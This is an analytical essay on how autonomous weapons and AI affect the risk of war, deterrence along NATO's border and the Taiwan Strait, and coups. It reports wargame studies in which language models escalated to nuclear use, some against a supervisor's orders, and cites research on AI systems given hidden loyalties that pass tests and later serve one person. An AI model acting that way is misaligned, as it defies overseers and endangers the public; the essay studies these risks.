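Fearon doubts that this extreme case occurs often. Even in July 1914, when European leaders had exaggerated ideas about the benefits of attacking first, they did not think that one side would want to attack however they settled their dispute. They had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the range of deals and make other causes of war more dangerous. He also shows that the effect depends on the kind of advantage an attacker has. If attacking merely takes fewer resources than defending, the range gets narrower but neither side has a reason to break its word. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat both more likely, war becomes riskier for everyone, and governments may avoid it more.

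The fighting in Ukraine suggests that unmanned weapons mostly help defenders. Small drones find and hit almost anything that moves in the open. According to Russia, they hit all 28 robots in the assault of late October 2026. Robots have helped Ukraine retake ground near Lyman, but nobody has used them for a quick conquest.

However, a technology can help defenders throughout a long war and still reward whoever strikes first. In 2023, for example, Hamas made a surprise attack on the links to Israel's remote guns. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia and damaged bombers on several air bases in one day. An army that relies on robots would have similar weak points, such as robot depots, satellite links and command software. If an enemy could destroy these in the first hour, both sides would have a reason to strike first.

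An army can protect itself against a surprise attack by spreading out its depots and keeping spare command posts. It can also program its weapons to keep fighting if they lose contact with headquarters. That removes much of the benefit of attacking the command system, but it also means no one can stop the weapons once contact is lost. Commanders may have to choose between making a first strike less tempting and keeping human control.

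### When machines react to machines

Suppose two armies line a border with autonomous guns that each respond to nearby fire, and one gun fires by mistake. If each gun that fires sets off two more on average, and each step takes three seconds, about a thousand guns open fire at the tenth step, half a minute after the mistake. If each gun instead sets off another only half the time, about two guns fire in total on average. These numbers are invented, but they show that the rules for returning fire matter more than the guns' speed, because the rules determine whether the exchange grows or dies out.

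Such an accident can become a war only if both sides let their machines respond without approval, the responses spread, and leaders treat the result as a reason to fight on. Each of these is avoidable. Commanders can require approval, except perhaps for shooting down missiles. They can limit a gun to returning fire at whatever shot at it. A small robot's machine gun also runs out of ammunition in less than a minute, though software-controlled long-range missiles would be harder to contain. If leaders on both sides believe it was an accident, they can call each other and agree that it was.

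In 2020 RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a study built around a wargame with AI and autonomous systems. The speed of these systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to show resolve, which is worrying because it means a government might deliberately give up control as a threat. RAND thinks machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. It calls the study exploratory and recommends more wargames, since this one cannot show how often such escalation would happen.

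A later set of crisis games, run in early 2023, found less cause for concern. Researchers randomly varied what human players knew about how much AI a rival great power used. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that this had no observable effect on the players' strategies. This is compatible with RAND's result, because the CSIS games tested how people respond to uncertainty about a rival's AI, whereas the danger in RAND's game came from how quickly the systems acted.

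### Losing a drone and losing a pilot

Unmanned weapons might also make crises easier to contain, because leaders have less reason to avenge a machine. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, tested this with military officers, as he describes in War on the Rocks. Teams played nearly identical games in which an opponent shot down one of their aircraft. He told some teams that the aircraft was a drone and others that it had a crew, so any consistent difference in their responses probably came from whether a crew was aboard.

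None of the teams that lost a drone proposed retaliatory strikes, while all of the teams that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate, according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk by Lin-Greenberg. He concludes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", as quoted in MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. Governments can shoot at each other's machines as a step between protesting and killing people. He contrasts this with 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane and captured its pilot, Gary Powers, leading to a diplomatic standoff and a cancelled summit.

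Lin-Greenberg also thinks that drones lead to more frequent confrontations, because leaders risk less by sending them. The overall risk of war then depends on how many shootdowns there are and how likely each one is to start a war. Suppose crewed aircraft lead to two shootdowns in a decade, each with a 20 percent chance of starting a war. The chance of at least one war is 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent. If drones lead to 20 shootdowns with a 3 percent chance each, it is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46 percent. With 20 shootdowns, drones would be safer only if the chance for each were below about 2.2 percent. Nobody knows the real figures, so we can't tell from the wargames whether drones make war less likely overall.

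The wargames also tested only the loss of a machine, but an autonomous weapon can kill people by mistake. If a gun mistakes a border patrol for an attack and kills ten soldiers, it makes little difference to their government whether the gun had an operator. An officer who tolerates the loss of a drone may still retaliate when a drone kills soldiers.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also put large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as national decision-makers while another model described the consequences of their choices. The five could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz report that all five showed some escalation, which was sometimes sudden and hard to predict.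 Peaceful actions were more common, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones.

Those models are now very old, but the problem persists in newer ones. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested 12 models, including Claude 3.5 and o1. According to Fujimoto and Benz, these models also took catastrophic actions without being told to and sometimes launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

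Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate experiment with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The 30 or so possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models received descriptions of these actions without numbers or a ranking.

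| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened or began strategic nuclear attack | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages in the last column amount to three cases of all-out war, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2's two cases came from a rule that simulates accidents by occasionally replacing a player's action with a more extreme one. The opponent sees the action but does not learn that it was an accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in the other, and the rule turned both into all-out war. With real forces too, an accident would probably do much more damage when both sides are already close to all-out war.

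Time pressure seemed to make a big difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not explain the whole change. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The most peaceful choice they made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 percent of their actions.

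When language models escalate in war games, the design of the game may be responsible, rather than any natural aggression in the models. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe games they ran at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Two nuclear-armed countries had a long-standing border dispute, and the models could set their own goals and describe their moves freely. The models avoided war, although they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. They avoided it again after the researchers gave one country new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that country to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

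League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and don't claim to have found the cause. Their games differed from Payne's in at least two ways: his models had specified goals and chose from a list of actions. They propose running a few hundred games with a single model, varying the goals and the list of actions separately. This would cost little and answer a question on which much of this research depends.

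If goals turn out to be the cause, this would be only partly reassuring, because an army that uses AI to plan an operation will nearly always give it a goal, such as keeping the enemy out of a town. If a model stays peaceful when it has no particular objective, commanders may therefore learn little about how it would behave when they use it.

Humans also escalate in these games. CSIS's *The Coming Storm* describes crisis simulations in which most participants felt drawn to escalate once a conflict threatened to become a regional war, even though they didn't expect to gain much from it. The fairest comparison puts people and models in the same scenario. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that did this, and the models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

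### What simulations can show about real forces

A language model playing a president is very different from the software in a sentry gun, which mostly finds people and vehicles in pictures. The crisis experiments provide almost no evidence about whether such guns would start a war by accident. They are more relevant to programs that advise commanders or plan attacks. Militaries already use language models for some of this work, but people still make the decisions and can reject a model's advice.

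Simulations can show that a kind of failure is possible and, when researchers change one thing at a time, what makes it more common, but not how often it would happen in reality. Because nobody dies in a wargame, players may take risks they would avoid in office. Models may also repeat history instead of responding to the situation. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Running one model a thousand times measures its behavior precisely but does not reveal whether it is biased.

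Lin-Greenberg's experiment is more informative than most because he changed only one fact and compared the results. A similar experiment could test accidental escalation by telling some officers that an autonomous gun had killed their soldiers and telling others that a human gunner had killed them.

### Arms races

Fear of falling behind could push governments to field autonomous weapons before they understand them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that small wars add to this pressure because they show everyone which weapons work. It says that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange such knowledge. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang think small wars are likely to speed up military competition in AI, but that the effect on the risk of a great-power war depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence. They caution that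 they are judging only the direction of a change, not its size.

An arms race need not end in war. The United States and the Soviet Union competed for more than 40 years without fighting each other directly. Kempkey and colleagues credit this partly to the fact that leaders usually had hours to decide and could talk to each other, though they note that the two countries sometimes came close to war. AI could leave leaders with less time to decide.

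A sudden lead in autonomous weapons may be more dangerous than a long arms race. Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining fail, and Fearon's model shows why. Suppose country A has an even chance of winning a war against country B this year, and robots will permanently raise that chance next year. A can offer B all of the disputed territory this year in return for peace, but it can't credibly promise to stay generous once it is stronger. B may therefore prefer to fight now.

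If *p*₁ is A's chance of winning this year, *p*₂ its chance from next year on, *c* the cost of war to B, and *d* the value that both sides put on next year's share relative to this year's, then B attacks when

*d* × *p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c* × (1 − *d*)².

Let *d* be 0.9, and suppose war harms B as much as losing the whole territory for two years. B then attacks if it expects A's chance of winning to rise within a year from 50 percent to more than about 58 percent. If war does only a quarter as much harm, the threshold is about 56 percent. Reducing the harm from war therefore matters far less here than the size of the one-year jump. If the same rise took ten years, A could compensate B for each small step with concessions.

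So far, unmanned weapons have not produced that kind of jump in military power. Russia and Ukraine have copied each other's drones within months, and building factories and training people takes time. A breakthrough in software could spread through an army much faster than a new tank, because the army can install it on thousands of robots at once. But to attack before the breakthrough, a rival would have to know it was coming, and governments try to keep such things secret.

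### What has happened when countries lost real drones

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large unarmed surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that shooting it down did not start a wider war because it was a drone. That is probably right, but the two countries came closer to escalation than in Lin-Greenberg's wargames. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian targets and then called them off, saying that killing about 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the drone's operators had to crash it into the water. The United States protested and went on flying drones in the area.

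Two cases are weak evidence, since American leaders had other reasons to avoid a war with Iran or Russia, but they fit the idea that governments tolerate the loss of a machine. Governments respond quite differently when a machine kills their people. In January 2024, an attack drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan, and within a week the United States hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. If an autonomous gun killed a foreign border patrol by mistake, the patrol's government would be in much the same position as the American government was, and would have to decide whether to believe that the killing was a mistake.

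## Whether robots on the ground deter attack

Armed robots could also prevent a war if they convinced a hostile government that its invasion would fail. This is probably the best argument for building them, and it appeals most to countries with long borders and few soldiers.

### Making an invasion fail

Deterrence by denial means discouraging an attack by making it likely to fail. A country can also threaten to hurt the attacker afterwards, for example by bombing its cities, which is called deterrence by punishment. An invader may doubt that threat, because carrying it out after the land is lost won't bring the land back and may provoke something worse. Denial is easier to believe because a country under attack has every reason to fire guns that already cover the invader's route.

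Suppose a small country guards 300 kilometres of border with 150 posts, each with one armed robot. With five operators per post working in shifts, it needs 750 operators. A platoon of 30 at every post would take 4,500 soldiers. If each post needs 11 new robots a month, as estimated earlier for a contested stretch of front, a three-month stock is about 5,000 robots. At the $10,000 or so that Ukraine seems to pay, they would cost $50 million, roughly the price of two new German tanks. Armed robots cost more than cargo robots, and the operators need mechanics and drivers to support them, but a country the size of Estonia could probably afford this.

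Preparing a border in peacetime is also easier than preparing a crossroads during a battle. Engineers can build shelters to fit the robots and bury cables for power and control. Nobody can jam a buried cable, so operators could keep control of the guns for as long as the cables survived shelling. Short-range guns fixed to a border can't be used to invade the neighbouring country, so that country has less reason to feel threatened. But machine guns don't stop tanks, so the border would also need mines, artillery and attack drones, as well as soldiers to deal with whatever got through.

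In Ukraine, machines have made it very hard for armies to take ground, but this may do little to deter attack. A Latvian commander quoted in *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around ‘autonomous zone’* (Ruitenberg, 2026) says that no vehicles move in the zone between the two armies because "any movement is destroyed". Russia has kept attacking anyway, with small groups on foot. *The Truth About Tripwires* (Reiter and Poast, 2021), a study of when foreign garrisons prevent wars, points out that the prospect of delay may not deter an attacker who is willing to fight for a long time, as North Vietnam was. However, stopping a war is harder than preventing one. A government that has already lost hundreds of thousands of soldiers may carry on with an invasion it would never have started had it foreseen those losses.

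### NATO's border and the Taiwan Strait

NATO wants to use Ukraine's methods before a war starts. Its Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative includes an "autonomous zone" where only unmanned systems would operate at the start of a conflict, backed by long-range weapons. The word "autonomous" is misleading because remotely controlled machines could do most of this. Brigadier General Chris Gent, who works on the plan at NATO's land command, told Ruitenberg that machines would take the risk and absorb the losses there. To show that this is already possible, he cited press reports that Ukraine had captured a position in April 2026 with unmanned systems alone. Zelenskyy announced such a capture that month, though he was probably describing the assault of the previous summer, and capturing one position is little evidence that robots can hold a border.

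So far NATO has mostly tested parts of the plan. German troops used ground robots in an exercise in Lithuania in September 2025, a test in Finland that December focused on communications, and Latvian troops tried out ground robots in May 2026. *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that the alliance expects a first ability to counter drones in 2027. Eight countries from Finland to Bulgaria come first. *Το ΝΑΤΟ χτίζει αντι-drone τείχος από τη Φινλανδία μέχρι τη Μαύρη Θάλασσα* ("NATO builds an anti-drone wall from Finland to the Black Sea"), published by myportal.gr, reports that five specialists in a recent trial took about four days to connect three kinds of sensor to Romania's air control centre. This is useful progress, but NATO would need far more than connected sensors to stop a Russian division.

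The plan is for sensors in one country to trigger weapons in another. Gent said that allies still have different rules on whether a sensor may trigger a weapon without human approval. Without a common rule, the network could detect an attack in Estonia but be unable to fire until someone in Latvia approved.

NATO's leaders stress that the network of machines will not replace troops and heavy weapons, according to the German newspaper Bild, as relayed by the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. The Greek news site Newsbeast reports that Germany is stationing a brigade of about 5,000 people in Lithuania and that Estonia plans up to 600 bunkers. Fakti.bg's *NATO boosts air defense over Baltics* reports that NATO's planners consider a deliberate Russian attack unlikely and say that no defence can stop every drone.

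The American idea for Taiwan is more ambitious, and less of it is visible. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, newly in charge of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told the Washington Post that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape". Large numbers of drones, boats and underwater vessels would make life miserable for a Chinese invasion fleet for a month, giving the United States time to bring in the rest of its forces. The strait suits this plan because it is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so a landing ship travelling at 15 knots would be exposed for nearly five hours.

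| Place | Built, tested or in use | Only announced |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's front | Remotely controlled robots and drones in daily combat, with soldiers holding the line | One corps' aim to replace a third of its frontline troops by the end of 2026 |
| NATO's eastern border | Exercises with ground robots, software that links sensors, some ditches and bunkers | The zone for unmanned systems; a first counter-drone capability in 2027 |
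| Taiwan Strait | An undisclosed number of American drones and unmanned boats | The "hellscape", a separate command for autonomous warfare, and nearly $55 billion that Congress has not approved |

The Replicator programme was supposed to supply thousands of unmanned systems by August 2025 but had reportedly delivered only hundreds by then. The 1,300 attack drones that the Pentagon sent to its forces in 2026 went to the Middle East. CSIS found that American drone makers each supply their own command software and that the armed services are building several more versions, which would make it hard to coordinate thousands of machines from different makers in the strait.

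Even if the hellscape worked, it would be area denial. It could sink an invasion fleet, but it would also make the strait unsafe for Taiwan's own cargo ships, and China might prefer a blockade to a landing. Most of the weapons would also have to be within range before the fighting began, because China could win before weapons stored in Guam or California arrived.

### What soldiers' deaths add

A garrison can deter an attack it could not stop. Thomas Schelling, the economist who shaped much of Cold War deterrence theory, explained this in 1966 with the example of West Berlin, where 12,000 allied soldiers, 7,000 of them American, faced the whole Soviet army. He wrote of the soldiers, "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths would make it nearly impossible for the United States to stay out of the war, and the Soviet Union knew it. A garrison that deters in this way is called a tripwire force.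 If robots had held West Berlin instead, the Soviet Union could have destroyed them all without killing any Americans.

Reiter and Poast think tripwires are overrated. In October 1941, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 people, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. After a bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut in 1983, the United States withdrew. Even an attacker that expects retaliation may strike if it can win before help arrives and then dig in. Berlin may also be a poor example, because archives opened since 1966 contain no sign that Soviet leaders planned to invade the city.

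Korea is their best case. When the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung asked Stalin to support an invasion in March 1949, Stalin first asked how many American troops were in the South. Kim said up to 20,000, a third the size of the South Korean army, and Stalin refused. By early 1950 only a few hundred were left, and in April Stalin agreed, insisting on a quick victory. By then the Soviet Union had also tested an atomic bomb, and the Communists had won in China. Still, the small tripwire force that remained did not deter the invasion, even though the threat behind it was real, since the United States entered the war within days.

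Surveys of Americans also suggest that tripwires have a weak effect. Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward described various attacks on American troops abroad and asked people whether they would support going further into the war. *The tripwire effect* (2023) concludes that the effect is "at best, far weaker" than analysts and policymakers commonly assume. An earlier version, *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), found that attacks raised support only modestly, and more because people wanted revenge than because they cared about the country's reputation.

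If soldiers' deaths add little to a country's commitment to fight, replacing soldiers with robots would sacrifice little deterrence. But if the effect of those deaths comes mainly from a desire for revenge, using robots would remove nearly all of it, because few people want to avenge a machine. The surveys measured only what Americans said about hypothetical attacks, though, while deterrence depends on what the attacker expects, which Stalin had to judge without opinion polls before the Korean War.

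Dan Altman, a political scientist who studies how countries seize land, disagrees with Reiter and Poast. In slides published by NSI (2018), he says tripwires are often the best tool against quick seizures of territory, though he warns that sending one can be provocative. Both views may be right. Reiter and Poast's cases are invasions of whole countries, in which the attacker accepts a war and wants to win it fast. Altman mostly studies attackers who want a small piece of land without a war, so even a modest risk of war may put them off.

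### How governments react to losing machines

*Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) reports the closest experiment on unmanned losses, in which officers retaliated when a crew died but not when they lost a drone. It involved only 28 people, in four teams that lost a drone and three that lost a crew. Still, the result is probably not luck. If losing a crew had made no difference, and three of the seven teams happened to be aggressive, the chance that they would be exactly the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35.

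But the teams had lost an aircraft, not land. In April 1982, Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from fewer than 100 British marines without killing any of them. Argentina's leaders hoped Britain would accept the loss, but Britain sent a fleet and fought a war to get the islands back. Nearly all of the roughly 1,800 islanders wanted to stay British. A government may fight to recover inhabited territory whether soldiers, robots or nobody guarded it. Using robots instead of soldiers probably weakens a country's commitment most where it has little else to fight for, such as on an uninhabited rock.

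Robots may also convey less determination because they cost less. Stationing soldiers somewhere shows that a government cares about the place, but leaving 20 cheap robots there may show only that it had them to spare. Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, has argued that the low cost of armed drones can make threats more credible, because a country can afford to keep using them for years. This seems right for a long campaign, but it helps less if an attacker expects to take an island in one night and face only a protest afterwards.

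A government could try to regain credibility by letting the guns fire without human approval. In *Out of the Loop* (2025), Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested a nuclear version of this idea on British members of parliament and two samples of the public. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO not to help. They found some evidence that people took an explicit nuclear threat more seriously if a machine would carry it out, but the results were inconsistent across the three samples. Public support for military spending was also higher than after a vague threat, which would work against the country making the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz say their findings may be relevant to conventional weapons but leave this to future research.

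The threat of an automatic gun is more credible than a nuclear threat, because the gun's owner might well want to fire at invaders anyway. Automating the gun removes the attacker's hope that the owner will hesitate, but it also removes the owner's chance to recognise a mistake. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which leaders program ever tougher red lines into the drones on their borders to look strong in negotiations, until one violation sets off a chain of automatic attacks. The temptation is plausible, because a leader can get a diplomatic benefit today from a setting that becomes dangerous much later.

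### Small pieces of land

Attempts to conquer territory continued after 1945 but became smaller. Attackers used to start a war and then occupy large areas. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman, 2020) finds that they now more often seize a small region and try to avoid war, preferring places with few people and no garrison. This kind of seizure, known as a fait accompli, leaves the owner to choose between accepting the loss and starting a war. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) finds that two-thirds of such land grabs since 1918 targeted a place whose status was unclear, such as an island between two countries or an ambiguous stretch of border.

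Attackers sometimes misjudge the territory's owner. Altman's newer book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 attempts at conquest from 1918 to 2024 and argues that miscalculated seizures started many of the wars since 1945, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). The data provide little evidence about the largest plans. An article in War on the Rocks notes that most scenarios for an invasion of Taiwan or the Baltic states involve conquering a whole country, which has been extremely rare since the Second World War.

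Attackers tend to choose places without a garrison, perhaps because even a few soldiers deter them, or perhaps just because such places are easier to take. Nobody knows whether attackers would treat a robot post as a garrison, but two cases in the South China Sea suggest that they would not. Since 1999, a few Philippine marines have lived on a rusting warship that the Philippines ran aground on Second Thomas Shoal, a reef that China also claims. Chinese coast guard ships have rammed their supply boats, but in the first 25 years China never stormed the warship. President Ferdinand Marcos said in 2024 that the deliberate killing of a Filipino would be very close to an act of war. China was much less careful with an American underwater drone, which its navy picked up off the Philippines in December 2016, close to the American ship that was about to recover it. China returned the drone five days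 later.

How much robots would help to seize a place, or to take it back, depends on what is there:

- An islet is the easiest target, because there may be nobody on it and a drone or small boat can deliver the robots. The owner can also cut off their supplies fairly easily, and most would then stop working within days.
- A border strip lies within range of both sides' drones. Each side can destroy the other's robots there, so it could easily become an empty zone that neither can use.
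- A mine is worth little without its workers. Robots could shut it down and use it as a bargaining chip, but the attacker would need people to get anything out of it.

If the attacker sends only robots, the owner can take the place back without killing anyone, and the attacker can withdraw without explaining any deaths at home. Both sides may therefore try to take the place more often. Schleusener, reviewing Lin-Greenberg's book on drones, quotes him as expecting "more but milder conflicts". Clashes may follow that pattern while only machines are involved, but it ends once either side lands people.

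### One island, two garrisons

Suppose two countries claim a small, uninhabited island. The owner keeps 50 soldiers there, and its neighbour is considering a surprise landing with 300. The 50 soldiers can't win, but they can refuse to leave, so the neighbour has to kill them, capture them or surround them and wait. If it kills them, the owner's government comes under pressure to fight back. If it waits, the owner gains time to send help. The neighbour may dislike all of these options enough to leave the island alone.

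Now suppose that 20 armed robots guard the island, with operators on the mainland. One night the neighbour jams their links and destroys them with small drones, killing nobody. The operators see blank screens, and their government spends hours finding out whether this was an attack or a fault. By morning the neighbour has landed 50 soldiers. The owner must now kill people to get its island back, so the neighbour's soldiers act as a tripwire that deters the owner.

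The robots also lack soldiers' milder options, such as blocking a path, shouting a warning or arresting someone. If the neighbour first lands a few men dressed as fishermen, the operators can only fire on apparent civilians or let them set up camp.

A little arithmetic shows how much the robots must achieve to make up for this. Let *s* be the chance that the landing succeeds and *r* the chance that the owner then goes to war over it. Say the island is worth 1 to the neighbour, a war costs it 3 on balance, and a failed landing costs it 0.5. The neighbour's expected gain from attacking is then

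*s* × (1 − 4*r*) − 0.5 × (1 − *s*).

| Garrison | Landing succeeds (*s*) | Owner goes to war (*r*) | Neighbour's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 soldiers, strong public reaction | 90% | 50% | −0.95 |
| 50 soldiers, weak public reaction | 90% | 20% | +0.13 |
| 20 robots | 90% | 10% | +0.49 |
| Many robots that usually beat off a landing | 30% | 10% | −0.17 |

With these invented numbers, soldiers who can't stop a landing still deter it if the chance of war is above about 24 percent. Robots that leave the chance of war at 10 percent have to defeat about 55 percent of landings to deter one. Few robots have come close to that in combat, and soldiers usually had to hold whatever the robots took. A neighbour facing both the strong robot force and the 50 soldiers would be tempted to land only if it expected the robots to fail and the public not to care.

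The second row also shows how a weak tripwire can help deter an attack. If soldiers raise the chance of war only from 10 to 20 percent, the neighbour still attacks. But if something else, such as an alliance, has already raised it to 20 percent, the 10 points the soldiers add are enough to deter the attack.

### When robot garrisons make peace more stable

Robots are most likely to prevent a war when they can delay an attack until help arrives and the attacker would then have to fight soldiers. NATO's plan roughly fits this description, as long as the machines work and the brigades stay. The plan would become riskier if governments used the robots as a reason to move soldiers far back from the border. Russia could then seize a strip a few kilometres deep while destroying only machines, and the allies would have to decide whether that was worth a war. No plan can treat the whole frontier as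 uninhabited, because the Estonian city of Narva, with about 50,000 residents, is right on the Russian border.

Deterrence also requires the attacker to know that the defence is strong. Armies can demonstrate their robots in exercises, but this helps an enemy find the robots' weaknesses. The robots must also be able to survive a surprise attack on their depots and communication links, because an enemy that could disable them in the first hour would be more tempted to attack.

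Taiwan depends more on denial than NATO's members do, because it has no formal defence treaty with the United States. An American force without crews would put fewer Americans at risk, which would make it easier for a president to send but also easier for China to attack. That drawback would hardly matter if the force could sink most of an invasion fleet. Until it can, the American sailors and air crews in Japan give China more reason to hold back, because killing them could bring the United States and Japan into the war.

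Robots are a poor substitute for soldiers on small, empty, disputed territory, where governments may be most tempted to use them. Soldiers on a remote reef deter attack mainly because killing them could provoke retaliation. The posting is unpleasant, and once robots can watch the reef, a government will find it much harder to explain to the soldiers' families why anyone has to be there. It could keep a small crew there to repair the robots, which need frequent maintenance anyway. Ten mechanics would provide much of the same deterrence as soldiers if the neighbouring country knew they were there.

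## Armed forces that do not need soldiers' consent

A robot force too weak to stop an invasion could still give a government more power over its own people. A ruler who wants to shoot protesters or stay in office after losing an election needs armed people to help, and some of them may decline. The argument that machines would remove this obstacle has four steps:

1. Rulers need many people to carry out their orders, including soldiers and police.
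2. Soldiers sometimes refuse, or stand aside while others remove the government.
3. Machines would carry out the same orders unless someone had built them to refuse.
4. A small group that commanded enough machines could therefore seize power, or keep it against almost everyone else's wishes.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed this argument in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. They worry about three situations. AI systems could be openly loyal to a head of state or a company's chief executive. Someone could give them a hidden loyalty, so that they pass every test and later act for that person. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a takeover. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that an automated army would be an unusually attractive target for hackers, because a successful attack could give the hackers control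 of the weapons instead of just disabling them.

Nobody is known to have carried out a coup with an automated force, so the best evidence comes from how human forces have behaved.

### When soldiers refused and when they obeyed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes two ways security forces restrain a government. Individuals and whole units can refuse particular orders. The forces can also overthrow the government, or let others do so, if it antagonises them or badly harms the people they come from.

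Both seem to have mattered in Moscow in August 1991. Senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home and sent tanks into the capital. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's elected president, resisted from the parliament building, and a few tank crews changed sides to protect it. The expected assault never came, and officers of the KGB's Alpha unit later said that they had refused to storm the building. They said this after the plotters had lost, when they had every reason to stress their refusal. The defence minister withdrew the troops on the third day, and the Soviet Union broke up four months later.

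In Beijing two years earlier, a general's refusal did not stop the crackdown. Crowds blocked the first troops that entered the city in May 1989, and General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army against the protesters. The leadership jailed him and gave command of his army to someone else. It then brought in troops from across the country, perhaps 200,000 in all. In early June these troops, with Xu's former army taking a leading part, shot their way to Tiananmen Square and killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

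Refusal therefore restrains a ruler only if it leaves too few obedient troops to carry out the ruler's orders. Rulers know this and choose forces they expect to obey. When mostly Shia crowds demanded reform in Bahrain in 2011, the monarchy put down the protests with Sunni security forces, many of them recruited abroad, and troops from Saudi Arabia.

Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth studied 323 campaigns against governments or occupiers between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent, and success was much more likely when members of the security forces changed sides. The defections may not have caused the success, because soldiers also desert governments that already look likely to fall. Naunihal Singh similarly found that officers in coups mostly try to join whichever side they expect to win, which is why plotters try to capture the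 radio station and persuade them that the coup will succeed.

Fewer people refuse to kill on grounds of conscience alone than one might hope. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion in occupied Poland told his men to shoot the Jews of Józefów and offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to it. According to the historian Christopher Browning, only about a dozen of the nearly 500 men took up the offer at once, though more dropped out after the shooting began.

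Soldiers' refusal to obey is therefore a limited check on rulers. It has stopped some, mostly when many soldiers doubted at the same time that the ruler would win. Autonomous weapons would not refuse, and they would also remove that doubt, because everyone would know in advance that part of the force was certain to obey.

### How many machines a ruler would need

A ruler would need to automate only part of the army. Suppose the ruler has ten units near the capital and needs three that will fire on a crowd. The table shows the chance of finding three if each human unit decides independently and machines always obey.

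| Machine units out of ten | Each human unit has a 5% chance of obeying | 20% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 32% | 95% |
| 1 | 7% | 56% | 98% |
| 2 | 34% | 83% | more than 99% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The right-hand column resembles Beijing, where a ruler with many units could tolerate many refusals. Machines make the most difference where soldiers are least willing to obey. With three machine units, the ruler no longer needs any soldier's agreement, although seven of the ten units are still human. Those seven could fight the machines, but if Singh is right, many officers would first try to judge which side was going to win.

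Real units watch each other, so their decisions are not independent. Refusal can spread through an army in a day, or no unit may dare to refuse first. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but a few dependable units would help a ruler in either case.

Remote control preserves some of the check that soldiers provide, because an operator can refuse to fire. But in the earlier estimate, 750 operators with robots could guard 300 kilometres of border that would otherwise take 4,500 soldiers. It is easier to find 750 loyal people than 4,500, and the operators would see the crowd only on a screen. If command software assigned the targets and the machines fired by themselves, a few dozen people might be enough.

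### Needing citizens less

Governments could also stop depending on soldiers without anyone plotting a coup. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and motivated soldiers. AI could supply much of that labour. Officials would have good reasons to use it, since rival states would be doing so and software does not take bribes or build its own power base. Public services might improve. But governments would have less to lose by ignoring their citizens, much as some oil-rich states can ignore people whose taxes they don't need.

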